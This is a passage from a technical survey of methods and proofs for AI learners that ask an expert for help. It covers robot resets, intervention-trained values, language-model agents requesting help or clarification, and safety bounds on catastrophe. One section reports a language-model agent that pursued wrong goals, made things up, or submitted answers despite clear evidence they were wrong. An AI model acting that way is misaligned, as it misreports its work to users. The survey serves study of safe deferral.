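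The researchers compared HULA with a learner that received a penalty each time it asked. They could change how often HULA asked by moving its threshold, but they had to retrain the other learner for each penalty size. Each training run in the slippery grids used about 70,000 expert calls. A person who took five seconds per call would need 97 hours for one penalty size.

In a grid with traps, the two learners did about equally well for the same number of calls. In another grid, with a shortcut between traps, the learner penalized for each call earned more reward. It headed for the shortcut because it had learned it could call for help there, whereas HULA had trained without help and tended to go around. But none of the penalties Singi and colleagues tried produced a learner that could complete this grid with two calls. They suggest that a penalty high enough to limit calls also made the task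 harder to learn. In the grid with limited vision, HULA did better when it could make more than two and up to eight calls, and the two were similar beyond that.

A learner that is penalized for each call has the advantage of being able to plan around the expert's help, but HULA's threshold is much easier to adjust. Someone still has to find the threshold that uses up a given number of calls, and, like RCMP's, it depends on the scale of the rewards.

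### Asking for a reset

Sometimes a learner needs someone to undo what it has done. A robot arm that has pushed a mug off the table can't practise with the mug until a person puts it back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls such states irreversible. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise them, so nobody has to watch the robot to know when to step in.

The classifier learns from a person's labels, but the person doesn't have to label every state. Once the mug is out of reach, it stays out of reach, so the program only needs to find the step where that change happens. It asks the person about the middle of the recording, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For 1,000 steps, this takes about 10 labels.

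PAINT also changes the reward to discourage the learner from getting stuck. An action that leads to an irreversible state earns ε less than the lowest reward in the task, and so does every step after it. If the lowest reward is 0, ε is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of that action is −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. The learner requests a reset when the classifier's estimated probability that the state is reversible is below 0.5. The person supplies the new labels along with the reset.

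In simulation, a robot learning to move a mug needed about 80 resets and 1,021 labels, and one learning to insert a peg needed 124 resets and 2,083 labels. Both needed roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. A simulated runner that could end up on its back needed about 750 resets and 8,748 labels, compared with 3 million labels for a method that checked every step. Both methods took about the same number of resets to reach their final performance.

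In a maze with trenches, the classifier was often wrong. It correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the learner could easily have left. These errors helped by keeping the learner on the path, but if the goal later moved, they would make the learner avoid safe areas and call for resets it didn't need.

Xie and colleagues point out a more serious weakness. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as reversible, and the learner will then go a long time without asking for help. They also prove an upper bound on the reward lost to the classifier's errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, this bound is larger than the most reward the learner could earn unless the classifier's predictions are within 0.005 of the truth in every state.

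The cut of 0.5 treats a needless reset and a missed one as equally bad. A needless reset might take a person a minute, while a missed one can waste thousands of steps of practice. If a missed reset is nine times as bad, the learner should ask as soon as the chance that it is stuck passes 10 per cent. The designer also has to choose the penalty ε.

### Learning from the expert's interventions

A person who watches a learner and takes over when needed also unintentionally shows the learner when to ask for help. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) uses these takeovers to train a value Q(s, a) to be high where the expert would step in and low where the expert would not. Cai and colleagues call it a proxy value because it doesn't come from a task reward.

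For each state s in which the expert has acted, the program compares the expert's action a_e with the action a_l that the learner would take now. The loss is

average of [Q(s, a_e) + 1]² + average of f × [Q(s, a_l) − 1]²

where f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions is more than ε, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the first term moves the value of the expert's action towards −1. Minimising the second moves the value of the learner's action towards +1, but only while that action is clearly different from the expert's.

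Suppose the expert steered straight ahead (0), the learner would steer 0.6 to the right, and ε is 0.1. The squared difference is 0.36, so f is 1 and training raises the value of the learner's action towards +1. After more practice, the learner would steer only 0.1 to the right, so the squared difference is 0.01, f is 0, and the second term vanishes. The remaining term lowers the value of steering straight, which also lowers the value of steering almost straight.

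These labels cover only states where the expert acted. A second loss, borrowed from Q-learning, spreads the values to other states by pushing each state's value towards γ times the largest value in the next state. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps before a likely takeover can get a value of about 0.9, so the learner can ask before the trouble starts. In a driving simulator, the finished learner succeeded 57 per cent of the time without the second loss, compared with 82 per cent for the full method.

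AIM's value also matched the expert's decision at the two moments where Cai and colleagues found ensemble variance misleading. In the first, the expert took over from a half-trained learner when the car in front swerved, but the variance was too low. In the second, the variance was too high, although the expert left a well-trained learner alone on a bend it could handle. Two chosen moments can't show how common such mismatches are.

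### How much AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger

In the main experiments, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. One task was driving through heavy traffic, and the other was finding a way through several rooms and opening the doors between them.

| Method | Driving: success alone | Driving: expert's steps | Rooms: success alone | Rooms: expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
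| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| The expert itself | 84% | – | 78% | – |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In driving, AIM's success rate was consistent with that figure, at 41 per cent higher than ThriftyDAgger's (82 compared with 58), but the expert did nearly the same amount of work with both methods. The expert controlled a slightly larger share of all steps with AIM, 24 per cent compared with 21. In the rooms task, AIM's learner used only a fifth as many expert steps as ThriftyDAgger's and still did better.

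The experts were neural networks that had already learned the tasks, although the paper often refers to a "human" expert. Cai and colleagues list the lack of human experiments as a limitation. Using networks as experts probably favours AIM more than it favours the methods based on variance. A network trained to drive well tends to do the same thing in the same state, so a large difference from its action is usually a mistake. If a human expert chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, AIM would label some good actions as needing help.

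### The settings AIM still has

In AIM, the learner asks for help only when the value of the current state is above a threshold β. The program sets β as a quantile, so that a share δ of the states in which the learner has acted alone have values above it. Cai and colleagues chose 5 per cent for δ. They say that AIM reduces its requests without a hand-tuned schedule and removes the need to set hyperparameters manually, but δ is itself a hyperparameter set by hand. AIM does have fewer hyperparameters than ThriftyDAgger, which uses two quantiles and five networks.

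This is the same kind of rule they criticise in ThriftyDAgger. As the learner improves, β falls along with the values. Even so, requests stopped on a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps the learner asked only near the obstacles, and after 4,000 it didn't ask at all, while ThriftyDAgger's learner was still asking near both the cones and the roadblock. Requests may have stopped because the learner no longer got into awkward situations.

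An expert also could not use δ to plan for how often the learner will ask for help. In the driving experiment, δ was 5 per cent, but the expert controlled 24 per cent of the steps.

The designer also chooses the discount factor and the number of runs the expert must watch from start to finish (two in this case). The program sets ε, the difference that counts as a departure from the expert, to the learner's average squared difference from the expert's recorded actions. It also uses ε to decide when the learner takes control back. The designer therefore doesn't have to pick ε by hand, but a typical error counts as good enough, and a typical steering error may be too large beside a barrier. In AIM's favour, the same δ worked in two very different tasks, though Cai and colleagues don't report results for other values.

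### Training a language-model agent to call for help

A language-model agent working through a long task can ask for help at any step, and the effect of one answer depends on what the agent does next. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* shows why asking whenever the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold works badly in this setting. Help raises the agent's chance of success, but when the agent takes over again, it makes the same kind of mistake and soon has to ask again. It can use up many requests this way without lasting improvement. The same estimate worked well when the agent only had to decide once whether to give up on a task.

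The remedy is to train a separate model, called the helper, to decide when to ask. Its training examples come from a calculation that includes what happens after each request:

1. The agent attempts 1,000 training tasks many times, with help triggered at random. The program records how often each state leads to each other state, with and without help.
2. The designer sets a price r for each request. From the recorded states, the program works out the best decision in every state and the average number of requests that would result.
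3. If that number doesn't match the budget, the designer changes r and repeats the second step, which takes minutes and needs no more help.
4. The helper learns to copy the resulting decisions.

The best decision in a state is to ask when

gain in the chance of success > r × extra requests

Suppose asking now raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70. It uses one request but saves 0.2 later requests on average, so it adds 0.8 requests in total. The agent should ask if r is below 0.20/0.8 = 0.25. If the agent were likely to get stuck again after asking, the same request might add 2 requests in total, and the agent should ask only if r were below 0.20/2 = 0.1. An agent that used a threshold on its current chance of success would make the same decision in both cases.

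In the harder of two kinds of household task, the agent had to find objects from vague hints while people moved things around. The agent was a small language model, and the help came from a better-trained version of the same model:

| Price of a request | Forecast requests per task | Actual requests per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | – | 0 | 30.0% |
| High | 0.4 | 0.4 | 47.5% |
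| Medium | 0.8 | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Low | 1.1 | 2.2 | 60.0% |
| Help at every step | – | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With the medium penalty per request, about one request per task achieved most of what constant help achieved. There were only 40 test tasks, so the difference between 62.5 and 67.5 per cent is two tasks. The forecasts of how often the agent would ask were less reliable than the calculation suggests. With the low penalty, the agent asked twice as often as forecast, and in the easier tasks it asked 60 to 80 per cent more often than forecast at every penalty level.

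### When an answer comes too late

A request also has to come while the answer is still useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value. They removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the task normally takes. The agent couldn't ask, so the results don't depend on whether it noticed the gap. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, on a benchmark that tests the use of software tools:

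| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about what to produce loses its value quickly, because an agent without it soon bases all its work on a wrong guess. An answer about which data source to use loses its value more slowly, because the agent can sometimes find the right source by exploring. Near the end of the task, an answer about the data source seems to have done more harm than good.

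Gulati and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. A late answer about a missing goal made almost no difference. In software repair tasks with a missing rule, an answer after 90 per cent of the steps still raised success from 56 to 68 per cent. Some of these figures also come from very small groups.

They then let three models ask on their own in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 per cent of the way through and Claude's came 50 per cent of the way through, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That seems harsh, because every task in the study had something missing, although agents could complete some of them anyway.

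### Noticing a gap and asking about it

Asking at the start isn't always possible, because some gaps in the instructions appear only once the work is under way. The benchmark by Elfeki and colleagues consists of programming and database tasks with three to five such gaps each. One example is a request to count "quick" pit stops with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it saw only the instructions, and 61 per cent when it could also explore the database.

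The benchmark measures the share of gaps that the agent asks about and the share of its questions that are about a real gap. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four out of five gaps scores 80 per cent on the first measure and 8 per cent on the second. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, scoring 53 per cent on both measures and completing 29 per cent of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 had a higher share of questions about real gaps, at 62 per cent, but it found only 29 per cent of the gaps and completed 15 per cent of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

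A learner can recognise that it is in trouble and still not ask for help. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, the model could have asked but submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, so a better uncertainty score would not have helped.

### Thresholds inside rewards and labels

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion weights to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. On tasks it had not trained on, it found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so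 it had probably learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

These rewards contain a threshold. In a task with four gaps, a question about a new gap earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end. If the question has a probability p of being about a new gap, it is worth asking when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 15 per cent. If an irrelevant question lost 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 35 per cent. Elfeki and colleagues chose the smaller penalty to encourage the model to try out questions, and report results for only this one set of rewards. The "human" who answered was another language model, which never got tired of irrelevant questions. For a busy engineer, a model that asks when it has a 15 per cent chance of being relevant could be exhausting.

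Training labels can contain a threshold too. *PACT* (2026) trains a language model to decide whether a robot assistant should ask its user what they want. The label is "ask" unless the robot's current guesses are good enough to act on, as determined by a judge or by the outcome. A stricter judge will therefore produce a robot that asks more often. Someone also has to choose the robot's daily limit on questions.

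A threshold on a score is easier to adjust than any of these. If the expert has less time next week, the designer can raise the threshold immediately, whereas a new reward or a new set of labels means training again. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* partly avoids this problem when it searches for the right penalty for asking, because it can reuse the recorded attempts for any penalty and retrain only the helper.

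*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) keeps the price of asking outside the trained model. A weaker language model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over to a stronger one when the expected benefit exceeds the price. A formula calculates the threshold from the price, so the model needs no retraining when the price changes. The difficulty lies in the estimate, as with the one-step cost rule. In simulation the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated, and the paper leaves open whether current language models' estimates are good enough.

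## What can be proved about asking only when uncertain

A learner can ask whenever it can't rule out being wrong, instead of estimating how likely it is to be right. Theorists have proved that some learners of this kind make few mistakes and few requests. A useful proof has to limit both, because a learner could avoid all mistakes by always asking, or all requests by never asking. Unlike conformal coverage, these guarantees hold while the learner is still learning from the answers. Some also give a formula for the threshold, but it contains quantities that a designer rarely knows.

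### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that may decline to answer. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a limit that doesn't depend on how many inputs arrive. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the standard also covers learners whose own actions determine which states they reach.

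If the expert's answers have no noise and the number of hypotheses is finite, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the expert's answers so far. It answers on its own when these hypotheses all agree and asks the expert when any two disagree. Each request rules out at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses the learner asks at most N − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose the instigator is Bob and the peacemaker is Cat:

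1. All three come. The peacemaker must be among them, so all six hypotheses predict no fight, and the learner answers without asking.
2. Ann comes alone. The two hypotheses with Ann as the instigator predict a fight and the other four don't, so the learner asks. There is no fight, which rules out those two.
3. Ann and Bob come. Only the correct hypothesis predicts a fight, so the learner asks again. There is a fight, and one hypothesis is left.

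The learner asked twice and could have asked at most five times. With 10 patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so it would ask at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for each group could take 1,024 requests.

This learner has no threshold, but it needs a tolerance when the answers are noisy. For example, it needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses of a biased coin to estimate the probability of heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, that takes 185 tosses for an error of at most 0.1 and 18,445 for an error of at most 0.01.

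A learner that must never be wrong can also need a very large number of requests for help. Suppose an action works only if every condition in some unknown subset of n possible conditions holds. A learner that guesses "it won't work" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must ask instead of guessing can need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests. With 40 possible conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million requests.

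### Learning from whole demonstrations

A learner on its own may have to try an exponential number of settings to open a combination lock, but an expert can show it a working one in a single demonstration. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) builds a general theory on this idea. The learner attempts a task and sees its rewards. An expert who could have done better then demonstrates the whole task from the same starting point.

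In the lock example, the learner at first assumes that every setting in the first demonstration is necessary. A later demonstration that opens the lock with a different setting shows that at least one tumbler doesn't matter. The learner therefore needs at most n demonstrations for a lock with n tumblers.

The general proof shows that if the learner does much worse than the expert on an attempt, then either that attempt or the expert's demonstration very probably contained something that the learner's model of the task predicted wrongly. Seeing the mistake corrects the model. If the model can make only a limited number of mistakes before it is accurate, the learner can do much worse than the expert only a limited number of times.

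This learner never reports that it is unsure. It acts as if its model were correct and leaves exploration to the expert, who may have to demonstrate parts of the task that the learner could easily have discovered alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, fixed this a year later by letting the learner output "I don't know" about anything it can learn efficiently by trying. The learner assumes that these unknowns lead to the highest possible reward, so it tries them.

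Before each attempt, the learner also tells the expert how much reward it expects, U. If the expert's own policy earns V on average, the expert gives a demonstration only when

U < V − (1 − 1/k)ε

where ε is the shortfall that the designer will accept and k, which is at least 2, sets how accurate the learner's model must be. Suppose V is 10, ε is 2 and k is 2, so the cut is 9. A learner that expects 6 gets a demonstration, because it doesn't know that something better is possible. A learner that expects 12 and will actually earn 4 gets none, because it will soon find out that it was wrong.

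The number of demonstrations then depends only on mistakes that make the learner too pessimistic. In a simulated block-stacking task, the learner needed demonstrations to learn when each action was possible, but learned on its own how often the actions failed. Reducing demonstrations this way is only worthwhile where it is acceptable for the learner to fail. The designer must also choose ε and k, and Walsh and colleagues note that a larger k can raise or lower the number of demonstrations.

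### A width that shrinks with data

Clouse's learner asks when the gap between its action values is below a fixed width. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, use a similar test but calculate the width from the data. Their learner estimates how likely the expert is to choose each action. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and the learner asks when

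margin ≤ 2γΔ

Here Δ is how far the estimates in this state could be from the truth, and γ converts errors in the model's scores into errors in probabilities. To find Δ, the learner compares its current estimate in this state with every function in its class that still fits the expert's past answers, and takes the largest difference. A function still fits if the sum of its squared differences from the learner's predictions, over all past requests, is at most a tolerance Ψ.

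Suppose γ is 1 and the learner gives the left lane a probability of 0.65 and the right lane 0.35, so the margin is 0.30. If Δ is 0.2, the true probabilities could be 0.45 and 0.55, which would make the right lane the better choice, so the learner asks. If Δ is 0.1, the left lane's true probability is at least 0.55 and the right lane's is at most 0.45, so the learner acts without asking. It picks the action the expert prefers, as long as the true function is among those that still fit.

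If the learner has asked m times in this one state and its estimate has stayed the same, Δ is about √(Ψ/m). With Ψ = 10, Δ is 0.2 after 250 answers and 0.1 after 1,000, and the learner stops asking after 444. If the margin were 0.03, the learner would need about 44,000 answers before it stopped asking.

For single decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

regret ≤ εT_ε + R/ε

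requests ≤ T_ε + RE/ε²

Regret is how many more errors the learner makes than it would by always taking the expert's preferred action. T_ε is the number of decisions where the expert's margin is at most ε. R measures how hard the functions are to fit, and is about ln N for a class of N functions. E, the eluder dimension, is roughly how many states in a row a learner can still get wrong after fitting all the earlier ones. The bounds hold for every ε at once, so nobody has to choose it. If the expert always has a clear preference, T_ε is zero for some ε, and the number of requests hardly grows however long the learner works.

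At a fork where the expert goes left half the time, the margin is zero and the learner may never stop asking. The theorem allows for this by counting all such states in T_ε, so it doesn't solve the problem of two equally good actions.

In imitation over H steps, the request bound becomes

requests ≤ H ΣT_ε + (H/ε²) ΣRE

with both sums running over the steps. T_ε now counts only unclear states that the expert's preferred policy would have reached. This is a reasonable assumption for driving, because a person may be sure what to do in ordinary traffic but not in an emergency that only the learner would get into. The bound itself is very loose. With 100 steps, 1,000 candidate functions at each step, an eluder dimension of 10, a clear preference at ε = 0.2 and no constants, it allows about 17 million requests, more than the learner could make in 170,000 attempts.

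Being able to ask matters a great deal when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues prove that when a learner has only a fixed set of noisy demonstrations, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Copying an expert without restarts

Proofs about DAgger and similar methods usually assume that the learner can start again after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner has a list of possible models of the expert and updates each model's probability whenever the expert acts. It considers every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability.

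Suppose there are two such models. One gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so the learner goes left 50 per cent of the time, goes right 30 per cent and asks the remaining 20 per cent. If both models gave each route 0.5, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1, and the learner would choose at random without asking. The learner handles the fork correctly because it copies how often the expert takes each route instead of looking for a single best one.

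If w is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the learner ever stops taking that model seriously is at most α/w. If θ is the probability of a request at each step and A is the number of actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³

Since the sum is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever, although the total number of requests may be infinite. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the expert in control stays unlikely with the learner in control. This result covers any disaster the expert reliably avoids, and nobody has to describe the disaster. However, the bound improves slowly as the event becomes rarer.

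A simulation tested the method on a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. With equal prior probabilities, the theorem's limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why the learner did well.

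The bound also makes α difficult to set. Dividing α by 10 makes losing the true model 10 times less likely but multiplies the limit on requests by 1,000. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but the designer has to estimate w, and they say they have no general guidance for estimating it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a learner that also seeks reward and hands control to a trusted mentor when its own plans look risky. The paper proves that the learner's average reward catches up with the best mentor's, and that the learner's own policy won't cause any given event that has a simple description until a mentor has caused it. It leaves to future work a version that a computer could run.

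### When one mistake is final

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreparable mistakes. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes the individual probabilities and learns only from the expert's answers.

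The first result is that, without further assumptions, any learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the expert never would. The proof divides the states into many small sections and gives each its own correct action. Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and the learner has asked in 1,000 of them. In the other 9,000 it can only guess. Each wrong guess adds about a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

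The positive result assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. It also assumes that an answer from one state remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If two states are a distance d apart, using the expert's answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, for some constant L. The learner then combines three rules:

- It asks at random with a small probability, and uses the answers to find policies that agree with the expert.
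- It picks an action from one of these policies.
- It asks if no past request in which the expert took that same action was close enough to the current state.

The last rule resembles the distance test in PI-SRL, except that a nearby example counts only if the expert took the same action there that the learner is about to take. The random requests limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one is. Together they make both the learner's extra risk of catastrophe and its request rate approach zero as the number of decisions T grows.

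Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to tasks where the learner must also earn reward and one action can permanently cut it off from good states. On average, its reward approaches the expert's. According to the paper, earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the learner could eventually ask in every one. The distance threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a state, and the number of requests grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million decisions, leaving out constants, this gives:

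| Measurements per state | Distance threshold | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% |

With 10 measurements, halving the request rate takes about 4 million times as many decisions. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might ask far less often, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a robot with a camera, which takes in far more than 10 measurements.

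If there is no expert, the learner can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove that such a cautious learner can still do well if all its inputs come from one fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore.

### What the proofs assume

| Work | The expert | The class of policies or models | Similar states |
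|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gives the true answer, perhaps with noise | Contains the true function | No separate assumption |
| Walsh and colleagues | Demonstrates when it can do better | Can learn the task's rules with few mistakes | No separate assumption |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Is noisy, but mostly has a clear preference in the states it would reach | Contains the function behind the expert's answers | No separate assumption |
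| Cohen and colleagues | May act at random | Contains the expert's policy, with a prior probability above zero | No separate assumption |
| Plaut and colleagues | Has a fixed policy, ideally a very safe one | Contains the expert's policy and has limited complexity | An answer stays nearly as safe nearby |

All five require the truth to be in the learner's hypothesis class. Suppose that in the bar example Ann and Bob both start fights and there is no peacemaker, a case outside the class. Ann comes alone, the learner asks, and it finds out there was a fight. It then keeps only the two hypotheses in which Ann is the instigator. Both predict no fight when Bob comes alone, so the learner wrongly predicts no fight without asking.

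Nobody can check that a class of neural networks contains a particular person's way of driving. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will never match a real expert exactly, and Li and colleagues list the problem as open. If the class did not contain the expert's policy, the distance test in Plaut's method would still make the learner ask for help in unfamiliar states, but the proof would no longer guarantee a limit on the number of wrong actions.

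The similarity assumption is also hard to verify. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray, where the risk might jump at a diameter of 3 millimetres. They argue that a good description of the state would then put spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The learner only has to measure the distance to its nearest examples, but most of the difficulty is in making that distance reflect danger.

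### From a theorem to a working threshold

Plaut's formula determines how the distance threshold should shrink, but not its size. Multiplying or dividing the threshold by ten gives the same rates of growth. If a designer records positions in centimetres instead of metres, every distance becomes 100 times larger but the threshold stays the same, so the learner asks far more often. The designer therefore still has to find a multiplier by experiment. The learner can run without knowing L, but turning the bound into an actual probability of catastrophe requires it.

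Sekhari and colleagues do give their constants, which make the learner extremely cautious. For 10,000 decisions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, one term alone makes Ψ about 988 in the simplest case, compared with 10 in the example above. A learner that met the same state 10,000 times and always gave the two lanes 0.65 and 0.35 would still be asking the expert at the end.

The calculations are also often too large to carry out. The 2024 version of Plaut's method keeps a weight for every policy in a list that approximates the class. For a million decisions, two measurements per state and a class of complexity 5, the list can have up to about 10³² policies. Sekhari and colleagues say their method is inefficient beyond simple classes such as linear functions, because it must search all the functions that still fit the data.

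They tested it with a small neural network on balancing a pole on a cart, replacing the limit Ψ with a fixed weight α on how well a function fits the past answers. They used α = 50 with up to three experts and 200 with five. The learner asked far less often than DAgger, though it took longer to reach the best performance. A weight of 1 mostly worked badly, while larger weights gave results similar to each other. The weight is probably easier to set than a raw threshold, but they still chose it by trying several values.
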